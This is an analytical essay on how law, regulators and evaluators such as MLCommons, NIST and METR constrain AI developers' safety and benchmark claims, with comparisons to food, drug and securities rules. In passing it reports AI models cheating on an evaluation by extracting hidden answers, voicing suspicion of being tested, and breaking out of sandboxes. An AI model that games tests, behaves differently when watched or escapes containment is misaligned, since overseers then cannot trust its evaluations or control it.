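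OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but SB 53 makes ambiguity useful to developers. Suppose Corvane promises not to release any model that solves more than 30% of a named set of hacking tasks unless a particular filter is on. A competitor promises only "appropriate safeguards where warranted". If both release a model that solves 40% of the tasks with no filter, Corvane has violated its framework and its competitor probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer at Corvane would recommend the competitor's wording next time.

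Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. Andrew Ferguson similarly read the undefined word "bias" against IntelliVision. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and its good-faith exception could help a developer that adopts a convenient but plausible reading of unclear wording.

A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so the public can at least see when a threshold has moved. The separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies regardless of the framework. A company with a very weak framework could truthfully say that it had complied with it, but would risk breaking the ban if it added that its model therefore posed no danger.

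### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The act covers any representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Florida therefore did not need a catastrophe or a framework to sue. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

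Florida quotes OpenAI's claims that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is core to its mission. It also cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and social media posts that encourage people to use it for health care. Altman had described GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket. Florida objects that the advertisements never mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

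Only one of the quoted claims clearly reports a test result. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out tasks with software tools, "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. The original sentence began by naming the benchmark, DSBench. Florida's lawyers started their quotation after the name, which makes the claim look broader than it was.

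The complaint also contains no evidence that the score was wrong. Florida cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, cases in which lawyers submitted invented citations, and examples of bad tax advice. The 45% figure covers several companies' chatbots, and none of the evidence concerns data science. To win on this claim, Florida would probably have to argue that the score contributed to a general impression of reliability, which the other evidence contradicts. That argument is reasonable under a law based on what consumers understand, but much weaker than a direct challenge like the FTC's case against Workado.

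The allegations about safety testing are more serious. Florida claims that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT was adequately tested. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. The complaint also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed". If Florida can prove this, a phrase such as "rigorously tested" could be deceptive even if every published score was accurate.

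Florida also brought claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the central accusation is that the defendants knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks.

OpenAI has denied responsibility for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). It first moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court because the state had referred to a federal law on children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal court sent the case back in September, ruling that it had no jurisdiction over claims under state consumer law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against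 OpenAI Back To State Court*).

OpenAI could respond to the advertising claims by pointing out that the chat screen displays a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida would answer that people see the advertisement before they see the warning.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy while the case continues. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and block OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. No ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

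An order that only told OpenAI not to misrepresent safety would add little, since the law already forbids that. The court would have to decide which statements OpenAI must stop making. A ban on the word "safe" would be easy to enforce, but it would also cover accurate statements, such as a claim that a new model is safer than the last one on a named test. It would also raise the free-speech problems that courts found in the off-label cases. A ban on calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers without evidence would be easier to defend.

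### The FTC's demands

The FTC is using similar powers nationally, but it has not yet accused Anthropic or OpenAI of anything. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

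If a company told customers that its safeguards worked but its private test logs showed otherwise, the FTC could now find out. A dangerous incident during a test does not by itself prove that an earlier statement was deceptive, however, especially if the company had described the risk accurately.

### What changes when a developer sells shares

Anthropic's filing to go public on 26 October 2026 gave potential shareholders a reason to check its safety statements. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue if the registration statement was false about a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

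Buyers of the shares don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company can't escape liability by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can use that defense, so they have a strong reason to ask for evidence before they approve a sentence about safety.

Rule 10b-5 bans deception in any medium in connection with buying or selling securities, including in launch posts and interviews that are not part of the registration statement. Investors who sue under it have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that the statement caused their losses. A misstated refusal rate on a website could meet this test if investors relied on it to judge the company's prospects, though the case would be difficult if the share price never moved.

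Many safety statements are opinions, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 applies to opinions. An honest opinion is not unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If Corvane tells investors that it believes its model is safe, they will assume that it has looked into the matter, and they would probably not expect the belief to rest on 500 fraud requests.

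Anthropic's amended S-1, dated 10 November 2026, is an example of careful wording under these rules. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes a large speed-up or expects one. Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do.

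Without that explanation, an investor could have thought that Anthropic's current models were already causing the speed-up. An investor might also have assumed that the threshold was still far away if the company had not made the disclosure. The subject was already contentious, since the independent evaluator METR said the same month that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. A company in this position also can't rely on calling its statement a prediction, because the federal law that protects many forward-looking statements by public companies, if they come with proper warnings, excludes initial public offerings.

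Describing a risk as hypothetical can also be misleading. In 2021, the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that investors could sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a warning about risks that might arise. They alleged that one of those risks already had. A developer whose models have broken out of a test should therefore not write only that they "may" do so.

Securities law protects only investors. A user harmed by a chatbot can't sue under it, and a misleading safety claim that helps sales may never hurt shareholders. Still, the law covers benchmark scores and ordinary harms as well as catastrophes, and the potential damages are far larger than California's fines. Bloomberg Law reported in June that OpenAI was also preparing to file for a public offering.

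### Three sentences

The phrase "our safest model yet" would be hard to challenge under SB 53, because most readers would not take it as a statement about weapons or mass casualties. It would be easier to challenge if it appeared beside a paragraph about biological risk. A new model might refuse dangerous requests more often than the old one but contain much more information about pathogens, so anyone who got past the safeguards could do more damage. If the developer's own tests showed this, "safest" could be materially misleading.

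A claim that a model is safer, on its own, would probably count as puffery under consumer law. Investors would also struggle to sue over it, because courts often treat vague optimism as immaterial. A developer can most easily avoid trouble by stating the specific comparison, as in "refused more of our biological-weapons test questions than our previous model".

"Passed external testing" is much riskier because it makes several factual claims. It implies that an outside evaluator set a standard, that the model met it, and that the test covered whatever the reader is worried about. Many outside evaluators set no pass mark. Apollo Research, for example, drew no conclusion about whether GPT-6 Astra was aligned, so it would be wrong to advertise that Astra had "passed" Apollo's tests.

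If the tests concerned catastrophic risk, SB 53's ban would apply, and readers could compare the phrase with the developer's required summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The FTC would probably treat the phrase as an establishment claim and ask for the proof. Investors could also sue over the phrase more easily than over "safest", since a court can determine whether an outside test took place and what the evaluator found.

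Anthropic used something close to the third sentence, "low risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior", when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The rating is an opinion, but it is more specific than a slogan. Some high-stakes behavior would also be serious enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. The rating's meaning depends on how Anthropic defines "low", which a reader might take as one chance in a million when the company means low compared with other risks it accepts.

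Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, and that this made its real-world behavior harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A company that publishes such doubts beside its risk rating has a good defense under *Omnicare* and under SB 53's good-faith exception. The defense weakens if a salesperson puts "low risk" on a slide and leaves out the doubts, because the customer cannot tell how uncertain the rating is.

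### Will companies say less?

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The commenter worries most that a regulator might wrongly consider statements misleading when they contradict prevailing opinion.

Florida's complaint gives this worry some support. OpenAI warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe prompts. Florida quotes the warning as proof that OpenAI had known about the danger for years. It also uses Altman's public remarks about human extinction to argue that the product's dangers outweigh its benefits. A company lawyer who read the complaint would be tempted to delete similar warnings in the future.

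But deleting the warning would leave a company more exposed to a failure-to-warn claim, which Florida has also brought against OpenAI. OpenAI's warning did not protect the company because it appeared in a technical report, while the advertisements showed a reliable assistant for farms and family businesses. OpenAI would have had a much stronger defense if its customers had also seen the warning.

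SB 53 also limits what a large developer can withhold by requiring it to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments in some form. A summary that left out an alarming result could itself be misleading. The good-faith exception protects a researcher who honestly reports a finding that later turns out to be wrong. A maximum fine of $1 million seems unlikely to silence a company with revenues above $500 million, although the bad publicity might.

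The more realistic danger is that companies will keep publishing but in vaguer terms. A statement such as "We assessed the risk and found it acceptable" meets much of SB 53's requirement for a summary and is very hard to prove false. Critics can check a statement such as "the model solved 12 of 40 tasks with its safeguards off", so a developer that publishes it takes a larger legal risk for being more informative. California could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to report the number of tasks, the safeguards and the margin of error, because no company would then gain by being the first to leave them out.

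## What conditions do evaluators put on the use of their results?

An evaluator can make developers state details such as the number of tasks or the margin of error as a condition of using its name or its test, without waiting for California to require them. MLCommons, the industry group behind two well-known AI benchmarks, sets detailed conditions of this kind. The outside evaluators of the most capable models mostly don't, and some work under contracts that let the developer control what they publish.

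### AILuminate: official grades only

AILuminate is MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots. It gives a system prompts that a malicious or vulnerable user might write, counts the answers that violate a safety standard, and grades the system on that count.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publish only official results that MLCommons has already posted. A company may link to the result or state the overall grade. If it states the grade, it must name the system, the language, and the benchmark's full title and version. It must also include the date it retrieved the result and a trademark notice.

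MLCommons also supplies a demonstration set and two practice tests, one of which uses the same private grader as the official test. Nobody may publish results from any of these. A developer can discuss its practice results internally if it labels them as unofficial and names the test. Without the ban on publishing, a developer could repeat a practice test until it got a good grade and then advertise that grade.

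A company may compare official AILuminate grades only if they come from the same version in the same language. It may not compare them with results from any other benchmark. It may average several grades if it lists each one and explains the method, but it may not call the average official. It also may not suggest that MLCommons endorses the product.

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, puts this on a slide: "AILuminate-certified. Safer than our rivals in every language." Nearly every word breaks a rule.

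| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "AILuminate-certified" | MLCommons gives grades, and "certified" suggests an endorsement |
| "Safer than our rivals" | Corvane names no rival, grade or version, so nobody can tell whether the results are comparable |
| "In every language" | Each grade covers one language |

If Corvane 4 had an official grade, the slide could instead read: "On version 1.0 of the English (US) AILuminate Official Benchmark for General Purpose AI Chat Model, Corvane 4 received a top-level grade of 'Very Good'." A footnote would give the retrieval date and the trademark notice.

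The new sentence is much better, but a customer still can't tell from it what "Very Good" means. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system earns that grade if it gives fewer than half as many violating answers as a reference system. If the reference system failed on 2% of prompts (an invented figure), Corvane 4 could fail on almost 1% and still be "Very Good". The grade below, "Good", covers systems with half to one and a half times as many violations as the reference, so one "Good" system can give three times as many violating answers as another. Version 1.0 also tests only single messages, and MLCommons excludes problems, such as bias, that take a longer conversation to appear. The guidelines don't require an advertiser to mention any of this.

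The conditions prevent a company from using one model's grade to sell another, which may have a different grade. In MLCommons's results for version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, for example, Google's small Gemma 2 9b got "Very Good" and its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got "Good".

### MLPerf: the word "unverified"

MLCommons' MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD use the results to sell hardware. Companies may publish results that MLCommons hasn't reviewed, but the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to put the word "unverified" next to every score and state that MLCommons did not verify the result. Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review.

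Every claim must name the submitting organization, the benchmark and version, and the system in the main text, table or figure. Further details go in a legible footnote. If the claim includes an image with text beside it, the footnote must not be part of the image. Results belong to either a Closed division, where everyone follows the same strict rules, or an Open division, which allows more changes. A company that compares two results must point out any difference in version, verification status, number of chips or division in the text, table or figure itself. OpenAI's table of ARC-AGI-3 scores, which mentioned the change of setup only in a footnote, would have broken a rule like this.

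MLCommons is particularly strict about energy efficiency. A submitter must use the power it measured for the whole system, not the rated power of the chip. The guidelines include an example with two systems, from which readers can calculate how much the choice matters.

| | System 1 | System 2 | Advantage of system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 1,000 | 900 | None |
| Frames per second per watt, using the chip's rated power | 4 (250 W) | 6 (150 W) | 50% |
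| Frames per second per watt, using measured system power | 2 (500 W) | 2.25 (400 W) | 12.5% |

Companies do use the "unverified" label. Nvidia reported nearly 900,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second for one of its systems in 2025, and AIwire (2025) described the submission as unverified in the same sentence. AMD later cited results it had obtained after the deadline and noted that MLCommons hadn't verified them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. In both cases the press included the qualification, which coverage of AI models' scores often omits.

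MLCommons also gives companies a separate place for promotional statements. Its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects 300-word statements by the submitters and begins by disclaiming them. AMD's statement opens by announcing its "most comprehensive" submission so far.

Anyone can report a violation of the MLCommons guidelines by email. The executive director and the chairs of the relevant working group decide whether the complaint is justified and ask the company to fix the problem. If they can't agree with the company, the working group can vote. Once MLCommons has notified the violator, it has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also:

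- request corrections to blog posts, papers and other published material
- have the company correct a claim it made at a conference
- name the violation in a public statement
- bar the company from submitting results in the future
- permanently mark its results as non-compliant, if it keeps breaking the rules.

Three business days is much shorter than the 14 months between Workado's last 98% claim and the FTC's final order. However, MLCommons does not seem to have published any penalty under these rules. Companies may be complying, or MLCommons may be settling complaints privately, and an outsider can't tell which.

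### NIST's different answers

NIST has tested other people's technology for decades, and its rules on advertising differ from one program to the next.

| Program | May a company use its own results to sell? | May it compare itself with named competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (search technology) | Not in advertisements or national press releases; accurate claims in brochures and on websites are allowed | Not on individual tests |
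| GenAI challenges | No, but it may make factual public statements about its results | Not in promotional material without written permission from NIST and the competitor |
| Face recognition, under the 2021 agreement | Yes, with a no-endorsement sentence and a link | The agreement sets no limit |
| AITE (2026) | Unknown | Unknown |

TREC is an annual event where research teams test search technology on the same data. NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results* requires anyone who compares systems to support the comparison with a statistical significance test and report the result. Participants must send the program chair a copy of any publication that refers to the results. NIST can exclude violators from future events. NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* (2012) explains that TREC is not a product test. A company may enter a research prototype that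 it doesn't sell, or deliberately weaken one part of its system to study another, so its score may reveal little about its products.

NIST's GenAI challenges, which test systems that generate or detect AI-made content, have similar rules. Participants may not advertise their own or anyone else's rankings, or mention NIST's results in a promotion meant to make people buy the product because of those results. They may make public statements about their own results if the statements don't imply an endorsement, and they may reproduce NIST's charts unaltered.

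A company could therefore report its score in a technical paper but not on a sales page. A launch post is a harder case because it both informs people and sells the product. The rules bar NIST's name from advertisements and any "similar public statement", which might well cover a launch post, so a cautious lawyer would leave the score out.

NIST gives companies that sell face recognition much more freedom. Its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) lets them use their results for their own purposes, as long as they add a fixed sentence denying any endorsement and a link to the test's website. A NIST fingerprint test has a similar clause.

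Companies advertise the results that favor them. NEC advertised that it had the highest accuracy in four of eight test categories, according to Biometric Update. ROC claimed to rank first among American developers (Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*), which doesn't show how many foreign developers did better.

Customers can check companies' claims about their NIST results because NIST publishes all the results with the companies' names. A company can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software. The published results also let the FTC show that IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100. An evaluator that publishes all its results has less need to control advertising, although many customers will never look at the full table.

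In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on private data. Participants must accept a Participation Agreement, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, but the agreement's text does not seem to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether NIST will restrict the use of AITE scores as strictly as it does GenAI rankings or as loosely as it does face recognition results.

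NIST will display the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and uncertainty for each result (NIST, 2026) and, according to its *AITE Overview*, will post results for every submitted system. It also warns that a model's performance on these tasks may not carry over to others. The warning matters because AITE started with only three tasks, all on images: controlling quantum devices, checking genetic variants and recognizing emergencies. A company that advertised its chatbot as "NIST-tested" after 641 trials with quantum devices would mislead nearly every reader.

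### When the developer sets the conditions

The non-profit METR evaluates frontier models, often before their release. METR (2026) signed a non-disclosure agreement to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

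That warning is guidance for readers on how to interpret the work, but it does not limit how OpenAI may advertise it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated often, for example by extracting hidden answers. METR got 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. Yet nothing in METR's published account of the terms would have prevented a salesperson from writing "over 270 hours, as measured by METR".

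METR negotiated better terms for its broader risk assessments, though the developers kept a lot of control.

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Review and approve the post | Publish freely whatever depended only on public information |
| Risk report on four companies, February to March 2026 | Withdraw silently before approving any disclosure; redact or anonymize its non-public information | Publish the report without the companies' approval |
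| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

Companies' right to withdraw silently from the four-company report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, may matter more than the redactions. If a company can leave without anyone knowing, readers can't tell whether the participants are typical or only those that expected to look acceptable. METR also admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

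In the later assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. The reason is plausible, and METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. After the GPT-5 evaluation, which had lighter redactions, METR's Sato listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said the removals did not affect the conclusions.

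A developer can also mislead readers by quoting an evaluator accurately but leaving out half of the finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but adds in the same sentence that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An advertisement could quote only the first half. METR could object in public, but a contract term requiring Anthropic to quote both halves would be more dependable.

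METR does not accept payment for these assessments and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs access to developers' models. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator that wants to see an unreleased model or its private reasoning has to accept terms that the developer finds acceptable.

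The other evaluators of frontier models do not seem to publish anything as detailed as MLCommons' guidelines. They rely on more limited measures:

- The UK's AI Security Institute said in its early documents that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. Its testing agreements with developers do not appear to be public.
- Apollo Research qualified its findings on GPT-6 Astra in its own statement.
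- ARC Prize verifies scores itself and labels the setup.
- LMArena tightened its policies after the Llama 4 episode.

A disclaimer helps customers who read the evaluator's report. Most customers see only the developer's post, so a condition on what the developer may claim would help more of them.

### Vacuum cleaners, toothpaste and databases

Organizations that test consumer products have faced this problem for much longer. Consumer Reports, the American magazine, long refused to let companies use its name or ratings in advertisements, so that nobody would suspect it of favoring them. Germany's Stiftung Warentest, a foundation set up by the government, lets companies advertise with its logo, but since 2013 they have had to buy a license. The logo has to show the grade and where the test was published, and the license runs for a limited time.

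A paid license puts the tester's rules in a contract and provides money to enforce them. But it also creates a conflict of interest, because the tester earns money from good grades and nobody buys a license to advertise a bad one. Stiftung Warentest reduces this conflict by buying its test products in shops and testing them before anyone can apply for a license. An AI evaluator would find this difficult, because it often needs the developer's help before it can start.

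The computer industry has a closer equivalent in the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which runs database benchmarks. Its fair-use rules forbid companies to advertise results that they have not officially published. In 2009, Oracle advertised in the Wall Street Journal that its database on Sun hardware was faster than IBM's, before it had published a result. The TPC fined Oracle $10,000 and told it to withdraw the advertisement. In October, Oracle published a result that supported its claim, but it had still broken the rule by advertising too early. A company can break American advertising law in a similar way, by testing a claim only after making it.

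A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company of Oracle's size. The ruling itself probably hurt more, because it was public and IBM could show it to its customers.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which runs benchmarks for processors, can also invalidate results. In 2024 it marked more than 2,600 results for Intel-based systems as non-compliant because Intel's compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions) contained an optimization tailored to one of the test programs. Customers running their own software would not have gained the same speed. SPEC's decision is strong evidence that an industry body will act against a powerful member, though many of the systems had long been on sale by then.

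### Trademark, contract and license

An evaluator can use trademark law to stop people from misusing its name. This works best against a false endorsement, such as "certified by MLCommons", but it can also work against the use of an old result. In 2019 the European Court of Justice considered the case of a toothpaste maker that kept printing the label of Öko-Test, another German testing magazine, years after a 2005 test. The magazine argued that the permission had ended when it published a new test with different criteria. The court held that the owner of a well-known test label can stop others who, without good reason, take unfair advantage of the label's reputation.

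Trademark law is much weaker against an accurate statement. American courts generally allow people to use a trademarked name to refer to the thing it names, if they use no more of it than necessary and don't suggest an endorsement. Copyright does not help much either, because it does not protect facts such as scores.

Consumer Reports discovered these limits when the maker of Regina vacuum cleaners quoted a favorable review in television commercials, which stated that the magazine did not endorse the company's products. A judge temporarily banned the commercials, but the federal appeals court in New York lifted the ban in 1983, partly because it found that the quotations were probably fair use. If Corvane quoted an AILuminate grade correctly but left out the language, MLCommons might have trouble winning a trademark case over the omission alone.

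American advertising law can help an evaluator even without a contract. Under a definition that the FTC discussed in the Federal Register in 2009, an advertisement that shows an organization's name or seal can count as an endorsement if consumers are likely to think it reflects that organization's findings. The FTC could then act against a false endorsement.

An evaluator can use a contract to demand more than trademark law does. Pell, the invented testing firm, could require Corvane to include the language, the filter and the margin of error whenever it quotes the result. Corvane would then break the contract by leaving one out, even if the rest of the sentence was true. But the contract would not bind a reseller that copies the slide or a journalist who repeats it. Pell would also struggle to prove how much money it lost because of an omission. It would do better to reserve the right to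 publish the full result if Corvane misquotes it, so it could respond without going to court.

A license for the test itself has a similar weakness. An evaluator can require people to accept its conditions before they download the questions, but once a benchmark is open, anyone can run it, and the conditions are hard to enforce against strangers. A company could also avoid MLPerf's trademark rules by reporting how many words per second its system produces on a named model without mentioning MLPerf, though it would lose the credibility of the name. Evaluators whose names customers recognize therefore have the most control, and a new firm like Pell has very little.

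### Do the rules silence critics?

Rules against misleading advertisements can also block unwelcome test results. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle responded by forbidding its customers to publish benchmark results, and other database companies copied the ban. In 2003, however, a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews or test results.

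Unlike those companies, which were protecting their own products, MLCommons is protecting a test. But its members include companies whose products it tests, and some of its rules are broader than necessary to stop misleading advertisements. Its ban on unofficial AILuminate results, for example, covers everyone. If a university researcher runs the practice test on a company's chatbot and finds that it gives dangerous answers, the guidelines allow the company to discuss such results internally but don't allow the researcher to publish them.

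MLCommons makes outsiders wait until two weeks after the official publication date to publish their own MLPerf results, by which time most of the news coverage is over. NIST's GenAI rules bar promotional comparisons from naming a competitor without its consent, which protects weak products as well as those that would be compared unfairly.

There are good reasons for some of these conditions. An amateur could run the test badly and publish a wrong result under a trusted name, which would be unfair to the developer. One of the practice tests uses a different grader from the official test, so its results may not match the official grade. Developers would also be the first to publish practice results if MLCommons let anyone do so.

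MLPerf's approach seems better for outside researchers. If AILuminate adopted it, they could publish their results labeled "unverified", while developers would still need an official grade to advertise. Currently, researchers could write their own prompts and publish a chatbot's answers without mentioning AILuminate, but readers would have no official grade to compare them with.

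## Should claims be approved before publication?

MLCommons checks the official results that companies quote, but it generally deals with a misleading advertisement only after somebody reports it. Some food, drug and investment regulators review claims before publication. A review that takes months would be useless for most AI claims, because the model could be obsolete by then. A two-week review, or a signature from a responsible person inside the company, might still stop many misleading claims.

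### Europe's list of permitted health claims

A food company in the EU may not advertise a health benefit unless the claim is on an official list. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* established the main list. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the evidence, and the European Commission and the member states then decide. A claim qualifies only if EFSA concludes that the food or ingredient causes the benefit, according to New Food's *Nutrition and health claims on functional foods in the EU*.

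Member states submitted about 44,000 claims for the first list. Many were duplicates, so the Commission merged them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries after merging | 4,637 |
| Withdrawn before assessment | 331 |
| Claims about plant substances, put on hold | 1,548 |
| Assessed by July 2011 | 2,758 |
| Claims authorized in May 2012 | 222 |

One authorized claim can cover several entries, so dividing 222 by 2,758 would understate the success rate. NutraIngredients' *EU rejects more than 90% of all health claims* (2016) reports a later count, in which EFSA had processed 3,108 claims by mid-2015 and the Commission had authorized 261, or just over 8%. The headline overstates the refusals, because the Commission had not yet ruled on 821 claims. If those were among the 3,108, the Commission had refused about 65%.

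More than 85% of the 222 authorized claims were about vitamins, minerals, fiber and fish oils, according to FAIA's *Health Claims*. Scientists had studied these substances for decades. EFSA's *Health claims (art. 13)* still lists all 1,548 plant claims as on hold. Transitional rules let companies keep using many of them, so a seller with an unassessed claim can be better off than a competitor whose claim EFSA rejected.

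The European Commission's *EU Register on nutrition and health claims* (2013) sets specific conditions for using a claim. For example, a company can say that arabinoxylan, a wheat fiber, reduces the rise in blood sugar after a meal only if the food has at least 8 grams of the fiber-rich ingredient per 100 grams of available carbohydrate. The company must also tell customers that the benefit comes from eating the fiber as part of the meal. David Jukes of the University of Reading explains that any food that meets the conditions can generally carry an authorized claim.

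Reviewing AI claims one by one in this way would be too slow. EFSA gets five months to assess a claim based on new science, according to its *Health claims*, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than three. A regulator could instead approve standard wording, such as "[evaluator] found [number] harmful answers to [number] health questions in [language]". The conditions for using it might be that the evaluator tested the product on sale, that the questions were independent, and that the developer disclosed every run. Any developer could then fill in its own numbers without waiting. The regulator would review the wording only once, but someone would still have to check that each developer met the conditions.

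### Drug advertisements: usually filed, seldom approved

FDA approves drugs but usually not their advertisements. Companies send FDA their promotional material when they start using it and don't have to wait for an answer. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the law forbids FDA to require advance approval of an advertisement's content. *Prescription Drug Advertising*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets FDA require approval when a drug might cause deaths or serious harm, the danger is not widely known, and the company has failed to publicize the danger properly. FDA has rarely used this power, according to *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a handbook from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff.

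Since 2007, FDA has also been able to ask for a television advertisement up to 45 days before broadcast. Under the U.S. Code's *Prereview of television advertisements*, it can generally only recommend changes, with two exceptions. It can require a disclosure about a serious risk if the advertisement would otherwise be false or misleading, and it can require the advertisement to include the date of the drug's approval.

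The rules are stricter for drugs with accelerated approval. FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate, such as tumor size, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. RAPS gives this uncertainty as the reason for restricting promotion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.550 Promotional materials*, while FDA is still reviewing the drug, the company must submit all promotional material it plans to publish in the first 120 days after approval. After that period, it must submit new material at least 30 days before using it. eCFR's *§ 601.45 Promotional materials* sets the same timetable for biological products such as vaccines.

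Accelerated approval is a better model for AI safety claims than ordinary drug advertising. A refusal rate on test prompts is a surrogate too, since customers care about what happens in real use. A regulator could require developers to submit safety claims before publication while the claims rest only on laboratory tests, and drop the requirement once the developer has good evidence from customers. A thirty-day wait is still long for an AI developer, but it could submit the claim while it finishes testing the product, as a drug company does.

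### A signature inside the firm

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision, relies mainly on the firms' own staff. A licensed senior employee, called a principal, must approve most advertisements to the public before the firm uses them. The firm must also keep records. How early FINRA sees an advertisement depends on the risk, according to FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* and its filing chart:

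- A new firm must file its public advertisements ten business days before it uses them, for its first year.
- A firm must file an advertisement ten business days early if it ranks an investment fund by a ranking that is not generally published or that the fund company created. It must attach the data.
- For some options advertisements, the firm must wait for FINRA staff to approve them.
- Many other advertisements for funds go to FINRA within ten business days of first use, as the SEC explains.

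The rule on rankings would work well for AI. Under it, OpenAI could quote an ARC-AGI-3 score immediately, because ARC Prize publishes those scores. OpenAI made the planted-flag test itself, so it would have to file its 0% result and the data in advance. A reviewer with ten business days might have asked for the fuller caveats that OpenAI added only after launch.

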